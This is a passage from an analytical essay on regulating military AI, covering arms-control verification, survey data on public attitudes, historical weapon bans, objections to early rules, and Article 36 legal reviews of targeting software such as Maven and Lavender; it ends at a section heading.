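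Military AI seems to belong in the dead zone. Software that finds a tank in a satellite image differs little from software that finds a lorry, and armed forces use such programs almost everywhere. An inspector who examined the Maven Smart System would see much of a US headquarters' intelligence and plans. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on both studies and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

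There are two reasons not to apply this to every use of military AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, which would exclude maintenance software and probably most decision-support systems. They acknowledge that states had little to gain from limiting many of these technologies, so the lack of agreements on them does not show that agreement was impossible. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable but limits on some uses may be possible. They say states must want a limit, which means the weapon must seem more horrible or destabilising than useful. The limit must also be clear, states must be able to comply with it and check that others do, and it helps if only a few states need to agree.

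States' ability to keep a rule is easy to overlook. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could likewise break an agreement without anyone deciding to.

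Lamberth and Scharre discuss several ways to check whether states are complying with an agreement on AI. Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could install a different version after they left. A device that reported every change would reveal this, but a harmless update just before a war might look like cheating. States could instead limit features that an observer can see from outside. If they worried about swarms of small attack drones, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also regulate behaviour, such as how an unmanned vessel must act near other ships, or restrict the computing hardware that AI needs.

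Nuclear inspections offer only a partial model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects inspectors of AI to face some familiar tasks, such as protecting secrets and tracking dual-use items across a whole country. It also judges that governments would accept less costly checks for AI, because AI security ranked fairly low among their concerns at the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. Nothing comparable can show beforehand that an AI system will not cause harm, and methods for reading a neural network's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

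States sometimes keep rules without inspections, as with the 1925 protocol against gas warfare and the ban on expanding bullets. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that armies followed the laws of war mainly because of reciprocity, the expectation that the enemy would answer a violation in kind. Reciprocity works only if the enemy notices the violation. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but the victims of an air strike cannot tell whether an analyst spent twenty minutes or twenty seconds on the software's suggestion. Even after the strike on the school in Minab, the public does not know what part Maven played.

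So the objection is strong against a treaty on how headquarters use decision-support software, or on AI's role in nuclear command, which CNAS also believes outsiders cannot observe. It is much weaker against limits on the size of armed drones or the conduct of unmanned ships.

### Winning support before the harm

People find it hard to be outraged by a weapon that has not hurt anyone. When states discussed a ban on gas shells in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody had developed such shells, so nobody could show that they were inhumane. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have similarly accused campaigners of exaggerating the danger.

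Current opinion on military AI gives some idea of how much support early rules could attract. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three of the uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, and three were lethal. Within each group, the uses left more or less of the decision to the machine. These are average ratings for three of the six uses in four of the countries:

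| | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The autonomous system had the lowest average rating in all nine countries, but that average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Respondents therefore distinguished between systems without rejecting military AI as such.

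The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for a more hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to letting machines kill was almost unrelated to overall support, though it was associated with lower ratings for the autonomous system. People who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see AI as dangerous and conclude that their own country needs it before its rivals get it.

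The answers also show that people can support a principle but judge a specific case differently. American respondents gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet the same sample rated a machine that does this at 4.31. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield and mentioned no civilians. Support for a campaign that relies on agreement with the principle may shrink once people picture a particular weapon.

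The survey does not directly measure support for rules. Someone can find it appropriate for an army to pick targets with AI and still want the law to require testing. Many opinions are also unformed. In France, only 567 of the 1,000 respondents rated all six uses. The fieldwork ended on 2 March 2026, two days after the war on Iran began, so the survey mostly records opinion from before the war. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of military AI.

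Even so, the pattern suggests that winning support for rules on more than autonomous weapons would be harder. People in all nine countries are already uneasy about machines that kill unsupervised, but a campaign about decision-support software would first have to convince them that there is a problem.

However, governments do not always wait for the public. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who considers public opinion "far from decisive" in whether a weapons ban succeeds. Political changes that have little to do with any weapon can also create an opportunity for an agreement. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

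### Three attempts to act early

A 2025 study defends *ex ante* regulation with three historical cases. The first concerns explosive bullets. Engineers had designed them to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 a newer kind also exploded inside the human body. Russia offered to give them up if other states did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868, where 19 states agreed to a ban. Britain insisted that the ban apply only to wars between signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

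In the 1890s the British began making a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body without exploding. The government said the bullet did not violate the St Petersburg Declaration, which banned exploding bullets. This was literally true, but the government struggled to explain how the bullet respected the declaration's spirit. In 1899 a conference in The Hague banned expanding bullets too, and the president of the commission responsible pointed out that the new text resembled one Britain had already approved. Some delegations backed the ban because they expected it to mainly hurt the British. Britain accepted it in 1907, partly to protect its reputation.

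Attempts to restrict bombing from the air were much less successful. In 1899 states banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected a more accurate airship to appear soon. By the time renewal was considered in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed it. Britain, which had refused to ratify the original ban, now supported renewal because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Too few states ratified the renewal for it to have much effect. States did agree to forbid attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns, a phrase that covered aircraft.

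In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, during a war with Turkey over Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Jurists drafted detailed rules on air warfare in 1923, but no state put them into force. A disarmament conference in the early 1930s rejected an American plan to abolish bombers, partly because civilian aircraft could also be used for bombing. On one reading, states did not formally agree on rules for attacking land targets from the air until 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

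Blinding lasers are the successful case of governing a weapon in advance. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments dismissed such weapons as science fiction. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet comparing them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War, so campaigners could draw on the horror of an old weapon to oppose one that nobody had used. Early the next year, two lasers capable of blinding people came on the market, which made the danger harder to dismiss. The United States dropped its opposition and its research programme, and states adopted the ban in October 1995. They gave up little, because armies saw limited use for the weapon and could still dazzle an enemy temporarily.

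The cases show that states can support limits on a weapon before it has done harm, though rarely for moral reasons alone. They gave up blinding lasers, which they expected to be of little use, but refused to give up aerial bombing once they expected it to be valuable. A weapon's promise can also lead states that fear falling behind to support limits, as Britain did in 1907. Countries that cannot match American or Chinese spending on military AI may want limits for the same reason.

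### Early rules as templates

The study's main conclusion is that an early rule can be worth having even if it fails to restrain the weapon. Lawmakers like to build on existing texts, and once a weapon has been regulated, it seldom becomes completely unregulated again. The study therefore recommends judging a rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what it contributed to later law.

Almost any rule would count as a success under this second judgement. A rule that holds has succeeded, and one that collapses can be called a template for a better rule that states have since adopted or might still adopt. The argument needs some result that would count against it, such as a later treaty whose drafters ignored the early rule and started afresh, or an early text that made things worse, for example by leaving a loophole that armies learned to use. Early rules would also deserve much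 less credit if states had regulated other weapons just as well without them.

By these standards, the case of the bullets is convincing. The 1899 text has a documented link to the 1868 text and closed a gap in it. The case of bombing is weaker. The 1923 rules did remain in use as an argument. The League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombings. But the 1977 treaty came 78 years after the ban on balloons, and its drafters could also draw on two world wars, so nobody can say how much the early efforts contributed. The laser ban restrained the weapon it covered, but the study names no later treaty that grew out of it.

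The history of gas weapons supports both sides of the argument. The 1899 ban did not cover gas released from canisters, and Germany used that gap, but the 1925 protocol banned the use of gas more broadly. Landmines and cluster munitions fit the study's argument less well, because states banned them only in 1997 and 2008, after armies had used them for decades. CNAS thinks the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible, which supports the view that new law builds on old. But the landmine treaty was not an early rule, so a rule can be a useful template without being made in advance.

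CNAS also uses a stricter definition of success, under which an agreement that fails to restrain states does not count. The two verdicts on bombing are compatible, because the early rules could be useful to lawyers later even though they failed to protect people in the bombed cities. Weapons also do not always stay regulated. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both worked for a time and then collapsed, and the study concedes that nuclear arms control has been deteriorating.

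The researchers picked three cases from a small number of candidates because their outcomes differed. This is a sensible way to find out what can happen, but three cases chosen this way cannot show how often early rules work. All three also concern a weapon that injures people in a way others can see and describe. Campaigners could compare a blinding laser with gas, but strikes planned with targeting software use ordinary bombs, and the problem specific to the software may be that an analyst skipped a check.

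The history shows that states have sometimes accepted limits on a weapon before seeing it used. It gives less support to the idea that a weak rule will become a strong one in time to matter. According to the study, the campaign for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons appears to have failed, now that Ukraine and others are using crude autonomous drones, but the work on definitions and on meaningful human control should still be useful later. That work will have served as a template if states eventually adopt binding rules that use those definitions, but not if they wait for a disaster and then write the rules in new terms.

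## The objection that governing in advance is unwise

Even a rule that states can agree on early may do harm. Critics fear it could stop armies from developing more accurate weapons, restrain only governments that respect the law, write a mistaken category into a treaty, or reassure the public while changing nothing. Most of these critics were arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons, so their points apply better to some other rules and military uses of AI than to others.

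### Forgone benefits

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, including their development. The American law professors Anderson and Waxman replied the next year in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which accepts that such weapons carry grave risks but argues that a ban carries a less visible one. Soldiers make mistakes out of fear, panic or vengeance, and their senses are limited. A machine has no life to protect, so in some settings it might identify targets more reliably, estimate civilian harm better or use less force. If states also banned research, later generations would never learn what benefits the ban had prevented. For this reason *Armed Robots*, the professors' article in The New Republic, calls a ban on research at the outset "especially pernicious".

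They do not promise these gains, and at one point write "assuming there are any such gains". In 2013 they thought engineers were a long way from software that could judge proportionality around civilians. For the near term, they expected responsible armies to build in crude limits, such as preventing a weapon from firing if it detects a person within a set distance of the target. Such a limit is itself an early rule, and it gives up little of the hoped-for accuracy.

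Campaigners replied that machines lack the judgement the law requires. Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, objects in the State Department paper *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that they asserted this claim without defending it. Ford thinks whether machines make correct decisions in combat is an empirical question that testing could answer.

Testing could help, but comparing a machine's performance with a human's may be the wrong test. Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock criticise such comparisons in a book chapter summarised in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025). They argue that adopting targeting software changes the work people do, rather than simply replacing one decision-maker with another, and that the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations about how the software will perform in a real war.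 Stories of Purpose's *AI in the battlefield* quotes their warning that even "a well-performing AI-enabled system" can have unintended consequences because of how people interact with it.

Woodcock's doctoral thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), describes how this can happen. Software can change how officers understand the facts, bring numbers into legal standards that call for judgement, and shift legal categories towards whatever is statistically normal. For instance, an officer who sees a percentage beside a name may begin to treat a legal question about doubt as a question about where to set the cut-off. Klonowska's thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and finds that armies introduce AI slowly and experimentally, adjusting models as they go. The promise of gradual improvement can then hide flaws that no adjustment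 will fix. This is a problem for the argument from forgone benefits, because its supporters can answer any present failure by pointing to a better future version.

None of this shows that the software harms more civilians than it saves, but it does suggest comparing a staff that uses the software with a similar staff that does not. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes part of the method. It recommends repeated tests under conditions that match actual use, measuring error rates for each component of the targeting process against a baseline of human practice. To settle the question, researchers would also need figures on civilian harm from comparable operations, both per strike and in total. The total matters because software that halved the share of mistaken strikes could still harm more civilians if it let an army strike three times as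 often. The Airwars investigation of Somalia had no comparable campaign without the software to use as a baseline.

Armed forces hold most of this evidence and publish little of it. Until they release more, the possible loss of benefits remains a good reason not to ban research, but it is a weak objection to a rule that requires evidence of accuracy before use, because such a rule would help show whether the benefits exist.

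### Restraint on one side only

Ford's main argument is that a ban on autonomous weapons would restrain only governments that keep their promises without inspection, because outsiders could not reliably check compliance. The United States considers itself bound by the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, while Russia and Syria have used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty with declarations and inspectors. Campaigners could not make the other governments comply through public pressure, since authoritarian governments feel it least. In Ford's words, "the rules would work best where you needed them the least", and the result could be a partial disarmament of democracies.

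Ford also predicts that many responsible states with advanced weapons would refuse to join, which weakens the argument because a treaty does not disarm a government that stays outside it. In November 2026, before a conference in Geneva, the United States and Russia both looked set to oppose talks on binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). If both stay out, one-sided restraint mainly endangers the American allies that join.

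The argument also counts against Ford's alternative. Ford wants states to rely on legal reviews of new weapons and to press China and Russia to improve theirs. Outsiders cannot check those reviews any more than they could check a ban. The better defence of reviews is that a careful army benefits from them whatever its rivals do, because it learns what its weapons will hit. An early rule requiring proof of reliable target recognition would benefit an army in the same way.

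Anderson and Waxman agree that a ban would have little influence on the states most likely to build these weapons. But they also observe that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one, so a less scrupulous state could field or sell one sooner. They therefore conclude that the United States should promote shared standards early, partly so that adversaries would face greater diplomatic consequences for making or selling such weapons.

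Ford's argument is strongest against rules such as a minimum time for reviewing each target. Such a rule would slow down an army that followed it, and the army's enemy could ignore it without being detected.

### Mistaken categories and implied permission

Treaties can outlive the technology their drafters had in mind. Two conventions on road traffic require every moving vehicle to have a driver able to control it, and in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, Smith (2020) considers it uncertain how they apply to automated vehicles. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls the wider problem "jurisprudential space junk" in the title of her essay on treaties and new technologies, *Jurisprudential space junk*. The phrase suggests a treaty that, like a dead satellite, is no longer useful but still takes up space.

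Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, had earlier found a similar weakness in the debate on autonomous weapons. A proposal for a ban went from a campaigners' report to a meeting of more than eighty states in little more than a year, yet Crootof found that nobody had offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons under the law of war. As a result, people often mixed legal, ethical and political arguments. A treaty written then could have made the confusion permanent.

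Automation grows gradually, which makes a definition harder to write. Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it points out a possible enemy and a soldier decides whether to fire. In a later version it attacks unless the soldier vetoes the attack. Later still it needs permission only when the predicted civilian harm is above a certain level. The soldier's part shrinks at each step, but it is hard to say where a ban should begin.

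Ford doubts that the moment of firing is the right place to look for human control. A fighter pilot decides when to shoot, but relies on software that has already sorted and interpreted data from many sensors, often about aircraft the pilot cannot see. Ford suggests that human judgement during a weapon's development and deployment may matter more for compliance with the law. If that is right, a treaty that defined control by who fires the weapon would approve some poorly designed systems and forbid some well-designed ones.

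A badly defined category can also leave a gap that looks like permission. The protocol on blinding lasers leaves armies free to use lasers that burn people to death, provided they otherwise obey the law of war. This example appears in a guest post on Just Security, a law and policy site, about whether states should ban particular technologies at all (Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*). The gap matters because, under the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 case about a collision at sea, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The longer and more exact a list of forbidden systems is, the more clearly it implies that unlisted systems are allowed.

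The best reply, from Canfil's *Convergent Flexibility* (2026), is that the danger depends on how drafters word a rule. Canfil separates two properties that people often lump together as imprecision. A *general* word covers a broad category, as "vehicle" covers carts and cars, while a *vague* word is one whose coverage people can reasonably dispute. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the rule would not have covered the first motor car, which appeared a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered the car without amendment.

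Canfil tested the idea on 450 people with legal training, recruited through American law schools, in a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The scenario was set in 2039, when a treaty allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Participants advised a government on whether a new satellite counted towards its limit. Canfil randomly varied three things:

- The satellite was either a small advance on earlier ones or had an orbit that never exactly repeated.
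- The treaty was either precise or imprecise. For example, one version referred to a "planetary barycenter" and the other to a "gravitational centerpoint", a broader term.
- The government either had no stake in the answer or wanted permission to launch.

General wording brought the lawyers' readings closer together, even when the technology was new and the client wanted a permissive answer. This was partly because the words were plainly broad and partly because the lawyers wanted to protect their clients from looking like rule-breakers. Canfil also compares two treaties on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, about 350 words long, covered several new technologies over five decades without amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more than 200 pages long, and states had to amend it to cover novichok nerve agents, which required the agreement of the country that had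 invented them.

The experiment shows how lawyers read a text, which is only part of how states behave. The participants were competing to write persuasive advice and had no secret weapons programme to defend, and the imaginary treaty had no withdrawal clause. A weapon can also still be used even if a rule covers it. Still, the result is a problem for those who want to build a treaty around meaningful human control. By Canfil's distinction, "meaningful" is a vague word, and each side can plausibly read a vague word in its own way.

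Implied permission is also less of a danger in war than the Lotus principle suggests. An army that used a system missing from a new treaty would still have to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions in any attack. These rules constrain states much less outside attacks, so a treaty that listed forbidden uses of AI in nuclear command could leave states freer to adopt the uses it omitted. Instead of listing uses, drafters can write general principles that leave some questions for later. *Treaty stasis* describes how treaties built on such principles can narrow the options when a new activity appears, while states work out the details by other means.

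### Empty rules

Drafters who try to avoid obsolescence may remove so much detail that the rule requires nothing in particular. Anderson and Waxman call this danger "vacuity". The lawyer Jordan Paust, writing about conventional and nuclear weapons, warned against reliance on "paper prohibitions and the pretense of law" (Paust, in *Controlling Prohibited Weapons and the Illegal Use of Permitted Weapons*). For Paust, a norm has to be reflected in what people expect and do. By that standard, an empty rule can be worse than none, because legislators and the public may stop asking questions once they believe someone has dealt with the problem.

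Such a rule would most likely concern human judgement. In the Asser Institute interview *The calls for 'human judgement' in AI warfare are not matched* (2025), Klonowska argues that developments in defence have not kept up with calls for human judgement. A treaty that required a human to approve each strike would reassure the public even if the human approved strikes without scrutinising them. Anderson and Waxman warned of this danger in 2013.

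Paust himself offers part of the reply. He thinks that even attempts to question and redefine norms help build a consensus for control, but this benefit is modest and hard to measure. A stronger reply is that existing arrangements can give people false assurance as easily as new ones can. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says that some powerful countries insisted for years that existing law and human oversight would ensure responsible use of military AI. The strike on the school in Minab drew attention to how much those safeguards depend on the quality of the intelligence, though it does not show that a rule on AI would have saved anyone.

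Diplomacy without binding rules can reassure people too. In 2020 Ford said the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the Geneva expert group had recommended were proof of real progress, and he urged critics to give the group more time. In November 2026 states agreed to further talks but made no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

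One way to spot an empty rule is to ask what an army would have to do differently if its government accepted the rule. A duty to "exercise appropriate judgement" would change little unless someone spelled out what it requires. Many armies would, however, have to start keeping new records if they had a duty to record how often officers reject the software's suggestions. New law should also fill a gap that somebody can identify. Blank (2025), in *New Treaty Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, traces calls for a new treaty to a fear that the existing treaties cannot protect civilians. Where those treaties already protect civilians, another text repeating them would add little.

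### Acting now or waiting

Anderson and Waxman call the wait-and-see view "shortsighted and faulty" because designs and opinions will harden. They want national standards to develop alongside the weapons and gradually spread to other countries. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, wants governments to write a manual on how the law of war applies to them. It cites a 2014 paper by Anderson, Waxman and Daniel Reisner on a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules before armies field the weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants states to act "before it is too late", but with binding rules and some outright prohibitions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of rule to make.

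A simple sum can show what the choice of timing depends on:

Value = chance of adoption × chance the rule fits × harm prevented − cost

A rule "fits" if it still addresses the real problem once the technology has developed. The cost includes negotiation and any benefits that armies give up. All the numbers below are invented, and harm prevented is 10 in every row.

| Rule | Chance of adoption | Chance it fits | Cost | Value |
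|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Late | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Early, with revision | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Early, with less support | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first two rows reflect Collingridge's dilemma, since the late rule fits better but states are less likely to adopt it. With these numbers, the early rule has a slightly higher value than the late one, 2.0 compared with 1.6. If states can revise the early rule as they learn, its chance of fitting rises to 0.7 and its value to 3.2. If they can't revise it and its chance of adoption is only 0.4, its value falls to 1.0 and waiting is better. The two options have equal value when the unrevised early rule has a 0.52 chance of adoption, so a fairly small error in guessing that chance could change which option is better.

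Allowing revision may also deter some governments, since they would be joining a treaty without knowing its future terms. In this example, allowing revision would no longer be an improvement if it lowered the chance of adoption from 0.6 to below about 0.43.

The calculation treats a rule that does not fit as useless, but a bad rule can do damage by creating a loophole or making a better one less likely. It uses a single probability of adoption, although Ford worries about which states adopt the rule. It also subtracts the full loss of useful weapons even if the rule fails, whereas armies would give up those weapons only if their governments accepted the rule.

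The table's most serious omission is the harm done while states wait. In the table, the late rule prevents as much harm as the early one, but no rule can prevent harm that happened before it existed. If harm occurs at a steady rate and the late rule arrives halfway through the period, it can prevent at most 5 units instead of 10, and its value falls from 1.6 to 0.7. Even the early rule with less support, at 1.0, would then be the better choice. Waiting does less damage if most of the harm lies far in the future. That may be true of language models that advise leaders in a nuclear crisis, but it is hard to believe of targeting software that armies already use in war.

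## First approach: general rules that do not name a technology

States can partly avoid the choice between acting early and waiting by writing rules that do not depend on a particular technology. A technology-neutral rule specifies an effect, a purpose or a duty, and lawyers, officers and judges apply it to each new system. The rule of distinction, for example, forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon the attacker uses, so states did not have to amend it when armed drones arrived. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the law of war covers all weapons, including future ones, and therefore applies to nuclear weapons, which the Geneva Conventions do not mention.

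The drawback of such a rule is that someone has to work out what it means each time it is applied. This is easy for a rifle, but for a program that scores people by how likely they are to be militants, a lawyer has to decide who must check the score and whether any score is high enough to justify an attack. The rule sets no threshold, and competent lawyers may disagree.

### The chemical weapons model

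The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains probably the best-known general rule of this kind, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. It covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and the ingredients for making such chemicals. These all count as chemical weapons unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

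A waterworks may therefore store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills a bomb with the same chlorine has made a chemical weapon. A laboratory that kept tonnes of nerve agent would break the treaty even if it described the stock as research material, because no research needs that much.

The treaty also has lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The amendment on novichok agents, which Canfil treats as a drawback of detailed drafting, added them to these lists. The general-purpose criterion had already made them illegal as weapons, so the amendment was needed only to bring them under the declaration and inspection rules.

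An equivalent rule for AI would be harder to write. Poisoning people is always forbidden as a method of warfare, so whether an army may lawfully possess a chemical stockpile depends on its purpose. But bombing a military target is lawful, and an army could use the same target-recognition program for both lawful and unlawful strikes. Limiting quantity would not help either, since an army can copy software at almost no cost.

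The law of war deals with this by looking at how a system is used. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) explains that the law regulates weapons as means and methods of warfare, so the test is whether forces can use a system in line with principles such as distinction and proportionality, whatever its physical form. The paper criticises AI rules based on computing power because they may miss AI that armies use as a weapon and burden harmless systems. The law's focus on use is a good reason to think it covers software, but it does not settle which programs need scrutiny before an army uses them.

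A closer equivalent to the chemical rule could be based on a system's function. It might cover any system whose output helps to decide whom or what to attack, unless the armed force can show how its staff check that output. Like the chemical rule, it would cover every such system by default and leave the holder to justify an exception. It would apply to the Gospel, Maven and whatever replaces them, but not to inventory software. However, "helps to decide" would cause arguments, because a weather forecast also helps to decide on an attack. Compliance would also be harder to verify than with chemicals, which an inspector can weigh, because the evidence of checking would be records that only the armed force holds.

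### How a weapons review works

The main procedure for applying general rules to new military technology is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". When states drafted the protocol in the 1970s, some wanted an international mechanism for these reviews, but the idea found little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons.

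The duty begins when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts something new. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads "study" broadly enough to include research that a ministry pays a university to do, and police surveillance software once officials see a military use for it. An early review can be brief, with a more thorough one to follow during development. A state that buys a weapon must review it again and cannot rely on the word of the manufacturer or another government. An old system also counts as new if it changes materially. For example, software that defends a military network needs a new review if engineers let it pursue intruders into the intruders' own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

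Article 36 does not say who should carry out the review. Buchan thinks that a committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser may do it, provided they have the legal expertise. According to a 2016 ICRC blog post, however, the article implies that states need a standing mechanism. Existing committees usually include people from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry, according to an ICRC factsheet. For AI, a standing committee is clearly the better choice because, as Buchan accepts, a commander in the field may lack both the technical knowledge and any way to consult the engineers.

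Reviewers first establish that Article 36 applies. They then look for a rule that specifically restricts the system, such as the one on blinding lasers. If they find none, they apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the system's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse. They check the system against all the international law that binds the state, so a surveillance system may also raise questions about privacy under human rights law. The review does not cover cost, ethics or military efficiency.

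Some lawyers would also test weapons against the "dictates of public conscience", a phrase from the Martens Clause, which covers cases that treaties do not. If this were a separate standard, it could rule out many weapons that target people autonomously, but Buchan finds that state practice does not support treating it as one.

A state may not field a system if every use of it would be unlawful, but if only some uses would be, the reviewers attach conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use.

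Few states appear to conduct weapons reviews at all. In 2006 only nine had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a review procedure. Buchan relies on a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. The estimate presumably includes the United States and Israel, which review weapons but have not joined, so only about one party in ten was known to comply. The estimate is seven years old, and some states may review weapons without disclosing it.

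### Whether decision-support software needs a review

Targeting software does not obviously belong to any of the three categories in Article 36. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and many states extend the term to whole weapon systems. Buchan therefore treats Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon. The system detects a rocket, predicts where it will land, determines whether to intercept it and adjusts the interceptor's course in one unbroken sequence. The Gospel and Lavender are not part of such a sequence, because an analyst and a senior officer act between the software's output and the bombing.

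Buchan classes these two systems as "means of warfare", equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. The term also covers Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, but not software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate. Klonowska argued in earlier work that targeting software needs a review at least as a "method" of warfare, meaning the general way forces use a weapon or other equipment.

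These readings are plausible, but the United States, which has the most advanced targeting software, does not have to follow them. It has not joined the protocol, and its policy requires reviews only of "weapons or weapon systems". A 1979 US Army regulation limits the term "weapon systems" to components that directly cause injury or damage. Maven would probably fall outside that definition, although military lawyers can still examine it in other ways.

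The Lieber Institute post proposes spending less effort on classification and taking a functional approach, in which reviewers ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, base a wider duty of review on Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it. That article does not mention weapons, and the duty continues after a system enters service. Buchan agrees that common Article 1 requires a review but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it applies only immediately before a state fields a system and covers only the law of war.

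The choice of test determines which systems a lawyer reviews. Buchan gives the first three answers in the middle column below, and the rest are inferences from each test's wording.

| System | US policy: weapons and weapon systems | Article 36, as Buchan reads it | Functional approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | Review | Review | Review |
| The Gospel and Lavender | Probably no review | Review | Review |
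| Terrain maps and navigation | No review | No review | Usually no review |
| Language model that advises leaders in a crisis | No review | Doubtful | Possibly, under the law on the use of force |

### Systems that change after approval

A review usually happens at a fixed point, but armed forces keep changing their software. According to *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, engineers already adjust AI systems at the front when their performance fluctuates. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said that armies usually cannot test updated systems adequately and that a small code change can have big consequences.

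The rule that only a material change needs a new review is hard to apply to software. A lighter drone is obviously still the same weapon, but to decide whether a software update is material, reviewers need to know how it changes the output. Finding that out requires much of the testing that the rule was supposed to spare them.

Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews extends them across the whole life of an autonomous weapon. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, also think that one review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that learn. Buchan does not think the law requires continuous review. This reading of the word "new" is probably right, but it leaves a weak safeguard. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, suggests that lawyers could look to cyber weapons, which also evolve, to learn when to review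 an AI system again.

A system's use can also change while its code stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and give Maven as an example. A lawyer's approval of the original image-labelling tool would not have covered the targeting functions that operators later discovered by experimenting with it.

### What reviewers and outsiders cannot see

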